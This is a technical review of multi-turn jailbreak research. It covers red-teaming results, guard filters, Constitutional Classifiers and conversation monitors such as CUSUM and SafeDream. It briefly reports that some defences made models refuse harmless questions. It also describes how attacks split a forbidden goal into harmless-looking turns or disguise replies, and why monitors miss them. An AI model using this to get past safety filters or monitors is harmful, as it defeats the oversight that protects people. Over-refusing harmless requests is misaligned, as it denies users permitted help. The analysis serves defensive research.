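By mid-2024, several defences had attack success rates below 10% on public benchmarks, where most of the attacks were automated and used a single message. Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack four such defences, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, through a chat interface.

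- DeRTa is refusal training. It teaches the model to refuse partway through a harmful reply as well as at the start.
- LAT, or latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal representations during training and teaches it to behave safely despite the disturbance.
- RR, or representation rerouting, is the circuit-breaker method described above.
- CYGNET is a proprietary system that also uses circuit breaking.

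The study used 240 HarmBench behaviours, including contextual ones. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then checked the conversations reviewers had approved. For comparison, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks and counted a behaviour as elicited if any of the six succeeded.

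| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| CYGNET | 0% in its developers' tests | 70.4% | Not comparable |

The often-quoted gap of 19 to 65 points covers the first three defences. Li, Han and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on CYGNET themselves, and its developers may have used a different system prompt.

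LAT and RR did almost equally well against the automated attacks, but the red-teamers' success rate was nearly 24 points higher against LAT than against RR. The red-teamers also succeeded more often against CYGNET than against RR, although CYGNET did better against the automated attacks. DeRTa, the refusal-training method, did worst against both kinds of attack. Training the model to refuse later in a reply evidently did not make up for the lack of multi-turn examples.

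We can't tell from the study how much of the gap came from the extra turns, because the red-teamers also differed from the automated attacks in skill, time and number of attempts. About 92% of the red-teamers' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to attack with a single message. The comparison also leaves out the undefended model, so we can't calculate how far each defence lowered the human success rate.

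The ASR also depends on whether successes after a breaker triggers are counted. CYGNET's chat interface ended the conversation at that point, but its API let the user continue. Counting those later successes would have raised the ASR from 70.4% to 77.5%.

The red-teamers' comments also suggest that these defences may make the models worse for ordinary users. One reported that RR could start producing gibberish during a harmless answer about doctors because the answer mentioned disease. Another found that LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after an earlier refusal. These are impressions from people who were trying to break the models, so they can't replace a measured over-refusal rate.

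Li, Han and colleagues released the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 user messages. It includes attacks from a separate experiment on a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. The researchers removed sensitive material and all of the models' replies, so anyone using MHJ for refusal fine-tuning has to generate new replies and decide where in each conversation the refusal belongs.

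Later work showed that automated attacks could also get past these defences in conversation. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on ten goals against the circuit-breaker model. This is close to the human red-teamers' 51.7%, although their figure is a share of 240 behaviours rather than of attempts. ActorBreaker's success rate was only 28.0% against circuit breakers trained on single-turn data, so testing against one automated attack can still make a defence look considerably stronger than it is against people.

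## What do input and output filters catch when each message looks harmless?

A filter on user messages has little to detect when an attack is spread over many turns, because most of the messages are harmless when read alone. A filter on replies can catch a harmful answer once the target model writes it, but not an answer that arrives in separately harmless parts. In the main comparative test, even filters on replies made almost no difference to X-Teaming. Anthropic has since moved its filters towards reading each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

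### How a guard model labels text

A guard model is usually a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to classify text. For a text x it produces a score s(x) between 0 and 1, such as the probability it gives to the label "unsafe". The filter blocks the text if

s(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless texts but misses more harmful ones.

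Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful. At a low threshold, the filter flags 90 of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes 999 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it flags only 60 harmful messages, but false alarms fall to about 100. Recall, the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, drops from 90% to 60%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, rises from about 8% to 38%. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R in one score,

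F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both are high.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of open guard models from Alibaba that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. To create the middle label, the team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then marked as controversial the texts that the two models in a pair labelled differently. Operators can choose the threshold by treating controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

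Neither mode is best on every benchmark, because benchmarks differ in what they label harmful. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scores higher, with an F1 of 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.

This also affects the comparison with other guard models. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard, an older open guard model. But that average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86, which is barely above WildGuard. The lead on replies is larger, with strict mode alone scoring 83.6 to WildGuard's 79.9.

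The most common guard models accept different amounts of text:

| Guard model | Text it can receive | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A user message, or a message with its reply | Safe or unsafe, with a category of harm |
| WildGuard | A user message, or a message with its reply | Whether the message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal |
| Qwen3Guard, generative version | The latest message or reply, with the dialogue before it | One of three safety labels and a category, plus a refusal label for replies |
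| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | The text so far, after each new token | A safety label and a category for each token |

The streaming version can stop a reply before the model finishes it. Each label takes into account all the tokens up to that point, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic.

### One conversation, four set-ups

Suppose that in the four-turn conversation from the first section, the forbidden text G has three parts, each harmless on its own. The replies at turns 1 to 3 supply one part each, and the reply at turn 4 joins them.

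| Text the filter receives | Turns 1 and 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | Ordinary questions | A request for more detail | A request for a finished version |
| Latest reply | One harmless part each time | One harmless part | All of G |
| Latest message and its reply | A question and one harmless part | A question and one harmless part | All of G and the request for it |
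| Latest reply and the full history | One part, then two | All three parts, still separate | All of G |

In this example, a filter that checks the latest message along with the reply gives no earlier warning than one that checks the reply alone. To give a warning at turn 3, the filter would need the full history and would have to recognise that the three harmless parts belong together.

Small changes to the conversation also affect which set-ups can catch the attack. If the reply at turn 4 uses substitute words for the sensitive terms, the filter also needs to see where the user explained the substitution. When the explanation is in the user's message at turn 4, the filter needs only that message and the reply, but when it came at turn 1, the filter needs the history. If the user stops after turn 3 and joins the parts elsewhere, no single reply contains G, so a filter on replies cannot catch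 it, however accurate the filter is.

An output filter that waits for the finished reply delays everything the user receives, while one that scores the reply as it streams may release part of a harmful answer before the score passes the threshold.

### What the 2025 guardrail study found

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of these filters in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They ran nine attacks against 13 defence configurations on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the filter let it through and the answer received the top score of 5.

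Two of the attacks were multi-turn. For ActorBreaker, they used 600 ready-made queries from SafeMTData, so the attacker could not respond to the defence. X-Teaming pursued 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests, and wrote its messages during the conversation. These are the results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the main guard models and for GradientCuff, the defence that did best against X-Teaming:

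| Defence | Text it received | ActorBreaker ASR | X-Teaming ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Input | 22.0% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Input and output | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Input | 15.0% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Input and output | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | Input | 14.3% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner | Input and output | 10.7% | 95% |
| GradientCuff | Input, plus the target model's gradients | 11.8% | 64% |

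GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate when it received the output as well as the input, while Llama Guard hardly changed it. None of the three guard models had a noticeable effect on X-Teaming. The rates above 91% don't mean that the filters helped the attacker, because X-Teaming writes new messages in each run and a difference of five percentage points is only five goals.

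GradientCuff measures how sharply the target model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. Its success against X-Teaming did not carry over to Vicuna, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 93% with GradientCuff and 96% without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training, because GradientCuff relies on the target model's own tendency to refuse.

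The output filters failed against X-Teaming, even though the four-turn example suggests that a filter on replies should at least catch the final answer. One likely reason is that the judge was given the harmful goal and the filters were not. Another is that X-Teaming revises its messages when an attempt fails, so it can keep trying until an answer gets through. The study does not test these explanations separately.

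The ActorBreaker results are easier to interpret but come from a weaker attack. Ren and colleagues reported a 78% ASR for ActorBreaker on the same undefended model, compared with 22.7% here. Their version could adjust its messages and start again after a failure, which probably explains much of the difference. A filter that does well against the stored queries may do worse against the full attack.

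Wang and colleagues class Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner as "session-level" when these guards receive both input and output, but their taxonomy also uses the term for monitoring a whole conversation. Their results therefore show how filters performed when checking a message and its reply, and are weaker evidence about monitors that track a conversation from its first turn.

Giving WildGuard the target model's reply as well as the prompt reduced false alarms but barely changed ActorBreaker's attack success rate (ASR). WildGuard flagged more than 10% of 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench when it received only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also received the reply. Checking the reply also takes longer, because the filter can't finish until the target model does, whereas an input filter can reject a prompt before the model starts.

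How much a filter lowers ASR also depends on which attacks it blocks. On a set of harmful requests in Bengali, WildGuard flagged about 20% of the prompts, but ASR stayed at 4.4%, presumably because the model already refused the flagged requests. Detection rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the filter and the target model together.

### Cheap wrappers around the prompt

Some baselines use no trained safety classifier. They change the prompt or reconstruct it, and each relies on a particular assumption about the attack.

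- Paraphrasing, or rewording the user's message, assumes that the attack depends on its exact wording.
- SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote over the resulting replies. This assumes that small changes will break the attack but leave an ordinary request intact.
- Backtranslation, which checks a request reconstructed from the reply, assumes that the reply reveals the goal and that the model would refuse the goal if a user stated it plainly.

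A gradual conversation relies on meaning, so it violates the first two assumptions. Backtranslation has a better chance of working when the final reply contains all of G, though it gave little or no protection in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If each reply contains only one harmless part, the request that backtranslation reconstructs will be harmless too.

Wang and colleagues found that, as expected, SmoothLLM worked better against attacks that append an optimised string than against multi-turn attacks in most of their tests. On Vicuna, it reduced the success rate of an appended-string attack from 89% to 14%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, only from 91% to 85%.

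Their ActorBreaker result for SmoothLLM is much stranger, because the ASR rose from 22.7% without the defence to 89.3% with it. Vicuna showed a similar jump. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM works mainly on appended strings, which could explain a lack of benefit but not a fourfold increase. An error in how the wrapper handled these conversations seems more likely than a real effect of that size.

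SmoothLLM has the worst average ASR in the study, at 30.3%, compared with 23.7% for the undefended model. Without the ActorBreaker column, SmoothLLM averages 23.0% and the undefended model 23.8%, so SmoothLLM is about as good as no defence and no longer ranks last. Anyone who uses the study to choose a baseline should look at the results for each attack.

### When a comparison withholds the replies

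A guard model can also look worse than it is because the experimenter gave it too little text. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a defence called G-Guard. It extracts people, things and ideas from all the user's messages, links them in a graph, and uses a neural network to classify the latest message. It also finds the most similar question in a database of labelled examples and adds it to the graph.

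The comparison used ActorBreaker conversations and reported recall as follows:

| Source of the questions | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | G-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 96% |

Huang and colleagues gave Llama Guard and WildGuard only the user's side of the conversation, although both guards can also classify replies. This matches the first row of the four-turn table, where there may be nothing to detect. The Qwen Team reports that both guards have F1 scores of about 99 on the direct requests in HarmBench. Their near-zero recall here therefore reflects how well the attack hides its goal in the user's messages, and doesn't measure whether they would have caught the replies.

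G-Guard also works without replies, so the test is a reasonable comparison of filters that must act before the target model answers. It doesn't show that ordinary guard models can't detect multi-turn attacks. Testing that would require giving the guards the replies too, and preferably the history in whatever form they accept.

G-Guard's results leave its false-alarm rate uncertain. On the HarmBench questions, every method's accuracy equals its recall, which suggests that the test contained only harmful examples. If so, a filter that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The JailbreakBench test appears to be half harmless, and G-Guard's precision of 75% and recall of 79% imply that it flagged about 26% of the harmless questions. Without the database lookup, the implied false-alarm rate is about 65%.

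The database's harmful examples came from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, as did the test questions. This overlap may be another reason the database helped, since the most similar example could be very close to the question used to build the test conversation.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that target a narrow set of severe harms, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models used the list to generate training examples, which the researchers varied by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Some of the automatically generated attacks had several turns.

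The system had two classifiers. The input classifier saw the entire input, and its training included attempts to set up a code that would disguise the reply. The output classifier saw only the reply. After every token, it estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the score passed the threshold. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the ASR was about 14% with ordinary safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

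The paper covers two systems with very different costs, and it is easy to combine the best figures from each by mistake.

| | Red-teamed prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main test | People, over an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions |
| Main result | No universal jailbreak | ASR below 5%, from 86% |
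| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Extra computation | Not the focus of the test | 23.7% |

The prototype's refusal rate would make it unusable in an ordinary product. For the later system, Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within set limits. One limit capped extra false alarms at 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They measured the 0.38-point increase on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions.

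Participants in the red-teaming had to find a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain, and apply it to ten target questions, so the exercise did not measure ASR in the usual sense. A language model compared each answer with a list of points from an unrestricted model's answers, and a score at least half as high as the unrestricted model's counted as a success. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part, and received 113 reports.

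No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine reports succeeded on more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five. So a system can pass this test and still answer several harmful questions. Participants tried gradual multi-turn attacks, but there are no separate results for them, so their attack success rate can't be compared with those for Crescendo or ActorBreaker.

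Many of the best reports exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that covered more of the listed points. The test also revealed an implementation error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Because of this error, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak.

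### Reading the reply in context

Later testing showed that classifying input and output separately misses some attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that scatter a request through a larger text or disguise the reply so that it makes sense only when read with the input. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49.0%.

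Their solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reassesses the exchange as the reply grows, with the preceding context available throughout. They used their existing input classifier without special training, which suggests that the text a filter receives can matter as much as how it was trained.

Reading every reply with a larger model raised the computing cost by half. Cunningham and colleagues then added a cheap first-stage classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

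C = c₁ + e·c₂

In the two-stage system, the first classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the second. The first used about a third as much compute as the second, so the system averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. The first classifier can have a low threshold because an exchange it flags gets another check instead of a refusal. Jain and colleagues had suggested a similar use for their perplexity filter.

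The production system replaced the first stage with a probe on the target model's internal activations, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. The probe needs almost no compute, but it requires access to those activations.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
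| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured how many high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found per thousand queries. An attack counted as one if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rate was 0.0089 for the exchange classifier, about half the 0.0187 for separate classifiers. Both systems were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the lower rate didn't come from refusing more of them.

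The counts are very small, however. If the two systems had the same underlying rate, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The rate also falls when red-teamers send more unsuccessful queries, even if the system is no harder to break. The two systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

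Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of queries, while the second is an increase in percentage points measured on conversations. Their own version of the separate classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073%, compared with 0.050% for the production system. The saving in computation is much clearer, as the production system uses about 29 times less than the separate classifiers and about 40 times less than the first exchange classifier.

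No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage or production system. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

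## Does a monitor that reads the whole conversation catch more?

It can, but published detection rates for conversation monitors range from 12% to over 90%. That range is only partly due to the monitors' design. It also depends on which text each risk score is based on, which harmless conversations the test includes and what counts as a jailbreak. Few tests include an existing model that simply rereads the transcript, but such models have often done well in them, so a new monitor should have to beat one.

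### Three designs

In the simplest design, a language model or guard model reads the whole transcript after each message and judges whether the conversation is unsafe. This needs no new training, but the model reprocesses the earlier turns every time, so the computation adds up as it does for a reminder repeated at every message. At 300 tokens per turn, the monitor processes 16,500 tokens over ten turns, compared with 3,000 if it read each turn once, although reusing earlier computations can reduce the work.

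A learned classifier over turns converts each message into a list of numbers, then uses a smaller trained network to classify the sequence. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that processes up to 24 messages separately, each cut to 256 tokens. A second network then compares the message summaries and can use individual words when needed. A standard model reading all 6,144 tokens as one text would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens in each layer. Encoding the messages separately reduces this to about 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively few.

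A running risk score is a single number for the whole conversation, updated after every turn. The usual update rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 as a method of continuous inspection.

### The cumulative-sum rule

Suppose a scorer gives turn i a score xᵢ. The rule converts the score into an increment

ℓᵢ = log [p(xᵢ | attack) / p(xᵢ | harmless)]

which is positive if the score is more typical of attacks and negative if it is more typical of harmless conversations. An increment of 0.7, for instance, means that the score is about twice as likely in an attack.

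If we knew that an attack began at turn k, we could treat the scores as independent and add up the increments from turn k to the current turn t. We don't know k, so the rule takes the starting turn that gives the largest total, or zero if every total is negative:

Gₜ = max(0, max over k ≤ t of (ℓₖ + … + ℓₜ))

Each of these totals includes ℓₜ. Without it, what remains is the best total up to the previous turn, or nothing if the attack began at turn t, and that is Gₜ₋₁. The formula therefore simplifies to

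Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with G₀ = 0

and the monitor raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold A. The zero in the formula matters because, without it, a long harmless opening could push the sum so far down that a later attack would go unnoticed.

Here is the rule applied to two invented conversations, with A = 2.5:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: increment | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
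| Attack: running sum | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | **2.9** |
| Harmless: increment | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Harmless: running sum | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The alarm sounds at turn 5 of the attack. A threshold of 1.5 on individual increments would never be reached, because the largest increment in either conversation is 1.2. Lowering that threshold to 1.1 would catch the attack but also flag the harmless conversation at turn 3, where one question looked suspicious. The running sum in the harmless conversation peaks at 1.5 and then falls.

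The sum takes roughly A/μ turns to reach the threshold, where μ is the average increment during the attack. In this example μ is 0.58, so the estimate is 4.3 turns. If an attack's turns score no higher than harmless ones, μ is zero or negative and the alarm will go off only by chance.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report the worst results for this rule in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They ran 1,000 conversations on each of six open models, using attacks that split a harmful goal over four turns. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the attacks succeeded.

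Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those (12.1%) and in 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%). An alarm was slightly less likely when the attack succeeded than when it failed.

| Target model, by share of alarms | Conversations with an alarm | Conversations ending in a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 17.9% | 34.9% |
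| Granite 4.1 | 17.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 12.7% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 | 7.3% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to an unmet condition in a theorem by Lorden. The theorem shows that the cumulative sum has the shortest possible worst-case delay as the limit on false alarms becomes very strict. It requires increments that average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack has begun. They argue that splitting the goal keeps every turn polite and ordinary, so the scores never start to rise and the guarantee doesn't apply.

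This is plausible, but they infer it from the low detection rate, not from the average increments. The threshold A may also have been too high for such short conversations. To set off an alarm within four turns, the increments must average at least A/4, and four turns are far from the limiting case that the theorem describes.

The type of scorer probably mattered more than the rule. Pratap and colleagues describe a monitor that inspects the accumulated conversation, but its running sum is built from the outputs of a turn-level scorer. If that scorer judges each turn alone, the sum can't capture a meaning that exists only when the turns are read together, and the monitor would have the same limitation as the single-message filters in the previous section.

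The audit also provides little evidence about the published monitor it was meant to test. The earlier work proposed checking the conversation after every turn but did not specify how to combine the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose the cumulative sum as the most favourable option in the literature. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual questions were more suspicious.

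Half the conversations were scored by keywords and half by a language model, and the published results pool the two. If the jailbreaks were split evenly between the two halves and the keyword scorer caught none of them, the language model would have caught about 24%, which is still poor.

The paper's results table compares the 42.1% multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) with a 13.3% single-turn baseline and lists the difference as a change of 28.8 points. This difference can't show whether the monitor helped or harmed, because the two figures come from different attacks, as a note to the table states, and there is no multi-turn run without the monitor. If every correct alarm had stopped the conversation in time, the ASR would have fallen from 42.1% to 37.0%.

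### SafeDream and detection delay

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, also use a cumulative sum, but their scores reflect the whole history. Before each reply, the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, processes the conversation up to the latest user message. A small network converts the model's internal activations into a risk score rₜ between 0 and 1, and the increment is

log(rₜ / (1 − rₜ)) − κ

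where κ is the average of the first term in harmless conversations. A message that looks ordinary alone can therefore receive a high score because of what came before it.

If κ is exactly the average, the sum does not tend to fall in harmless conversations, so a long harmless one is more likely to reach the threshold by chance. A slightly larger κ would reduce this risk but delay the alarm.

When the sum is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates eight continuations of the conversation from attack messages and eight from harmless ones. Each is three turns long and is a sequence of internal states rather than text. If the attack continuations end with much higher sums than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

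To measure timing, Yan and colleagues define

lead = c − d

where d is the turn of the first alarm and c is the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers judge the reply harmful. A positive lead means that the alarm came before the harmful reply. These are their results on XGuard-Train, the dataset built with X-Teaming:

| Defence | Attacks detected | False alarms | Average lead, in turns |
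|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 72.6% | 22.4% | −0.53 |
| Circuit breakers | 84.5% | 9.4% | 0.25 |
| TARS, safety training by reinforcement learning | 85.4% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |

On two other datasets, SafeDream's lead was 1.20 and 1.06 turns, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% and 8.0%.

SafeDream's clearest advantage over the two training-based defences is timing, since its detection rate was only three or four points higher. But an earlier alarm doesn't always prevent more harm, because an alarm on the same turn as the harmful reply (a lead of zero) is enough to block it if the system checks the reply before the user receives it. An alarm one turn earlier mainly keeps the attacker from getting the partly harmful replies that lead up to the full answer. Attacks that never set off the alarm have no lead to average, so the average lead means little without the detection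 rate.

The lead also depends heavily on when a reply counts as harmful. If one classifier is enough, SafeDream's average lead on XGuard-Train drops from 1.11 to −1.53 turns. If all three must agree, the lead rises to 1.54. SafeDream kept the longest lead under every definition, so its ranking is more reliable than the claim that it warns a full turn ahead.

With only the cumulative sum removed, the monitor detected 93.8% of attacks with a lead of 1.49 turns, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Waiting for evidence to accumulate therefore made alarms later and more reliable. With only the simulated continuations removed, the lead was 0.53 turns.

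The baselines may have done worse than they could have. Yan and colleagues ran WildGuard and four other guard models on each turn independently, so no guard model could use the full history. They counted circuit breakers as detecting an attack only when the model refused, although circuit breakers often produce gibberish instead. The harmless conversations were also unusually clean, because GPT-4o wrote them and the researchers replaced any that one of the three classifiers flagged. SafeDream also needs access to the target model's activations, and all the tests used one small model.

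### Classifiers trained on conversations

Hu and colleagues report the highest detection rate. They trained their hierarchical classifier on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, including 5,856 jailbreaks.

| Detector | Jailbreaks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, two of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |
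| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained classifier on the average of all messages | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Hierarchical classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The two Llama rows give the most direct comparison between reading the whole conversation and reading only part of it. With the full conversation, the model caught almost the same share of jailbreaks as with the last four messages, at almost the same false-alarm rate. The prompts also differed, since the full-conversation version asked separately about intent, possible harm and known attack patterns. Even so, giving a model the full history clearly doesn't guarantee that it will detect jailbreaks better.

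The classifier that averages the messages uses the same type of encoder as the hierarchical classifier but ignores message order, and it nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7. Much of the hierarchical classifier's lead over Claude therefore probably comes from training on thousands of similar examples. The hierarchical classifier's second network accounts for the further rise from 75.6% to 92.1%.

Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched the training set, including those that shared only an opening or closing message. But the two sets contain many of the same kinds of attack, and about 55% of the test jailbreaks were synthetic conversations generated to fill gaps in existing datasets. The results are therefore weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. The researchers also scored complete conversations with only the final reply removed, so the results don't include a detection delay.

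In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give their monitor less text and have it track three signals instead: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed, and whether refusals are becoming less frequent. A small recurrent network called CRA-Net combines these signals turn by turn.

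They measured performance mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On 240 synthetic eight-turn conversations, 120 of them harmless, a weighted sum of the three signals had an AUC of 0.60 and CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.99. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, CRA-Net wrongly flagged one harmless conversation (0.8%).

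Much of this success came from the wording of the templates used to generate the conversations. When Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment with reworded templates, CRA-Net's AUC fell to 0.83 and its false-alarm rate rose to 42.5%. A variant trained to rely less on the type of attack had an AUC of 0.92 in both experiments, with a false-alarm rate of 29.2% on the original templates and 17.5% on the reworded ones.

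CRA-Net did even worse on some types of attack that were missing from its training data. It scored 0.45 on requests split into fragments. On attempts to piece together private information it scored 0.00, because it gave every harmless conversation a higher risk score than every attack. Those harmless conversations were about famous historical figures, whose names the monitor counted as disclosed information.

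On the original templates, CRA-Net raised the alarm with an average of 1.83 turns remaining, and the variant with 3.65. The paper defines this measure as turns until the attack starts but discusses the results as turns until the conversation ends, so neither figure is comparable with SafeDream's lead. The variant raised alarms earlier, but its false-alarm rate was 29.2%, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net.

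### Rereading the transcript as a baseline

Mishra and colleagues also tested existing models on complete transcripts. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, separated all the attacks from the harmless conversations in both versions of the synthetic test. On a larger set with two more types of attack, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC above 0.99 without training on the data.

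A further test used 750 attacks that the researchers describe as human-written and 222 real harmless conversations, each three turns long. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997, CRA-Net 0.919 and Llama Guard 3 0.695. The Qwen3Guard result needs checking, because the same table lists a 100% false-alarm rate for it at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks, which is impossible with an AUC of 0.997.

Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini too slow and costly for a working monitor, and they object to sending full transcripts to another company. The delay of one to three seconds and the loss of privacy are real disadvantages, but the cost seems less serious. They put it at about $0.0003 per conversation, and rereading an eight-turn conversation after every turn would still cost only perhaps four or five times as much.

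These models scored finished transcripts, so the results don't show how early the models would have raised an alarm. A monitor that checks after every turn also has more chances to raise a false alarm. A fair test would run the rereading model on each partial conversation, under the same limit on false alarms as the new monitor. Neither SafeDream's evaluation nor the August 2026 audit includes such a baseline.

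### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of the test:

| Monitor | Test conversations | Attacks detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, Pratap and colleagues | 6,000 attack conversations on six models | 12.1% of successful attacks | 15.1% of failed attacks | Not given |
| SafeDream | XGuard-Train attacks and harmless conversations by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns before a harmful reply |
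| Hierarchical classifier | 14,038 real and synthetic conversations | 92.1% | 2.8% | Not given |
| CRA-Net, original templates | 240 synthetic conversations | About 90%, set in advance | 0.8% | 1.83 turns remaining |

SafeDream and the audit use nearly the same rule, so the rule can't explain the gap between them. SafeDream's scores already reflect the earlier turns before they are added together, but the audit's scores apparently did not. SafeDream was also trained on the same datasets that supplied its test conversations.

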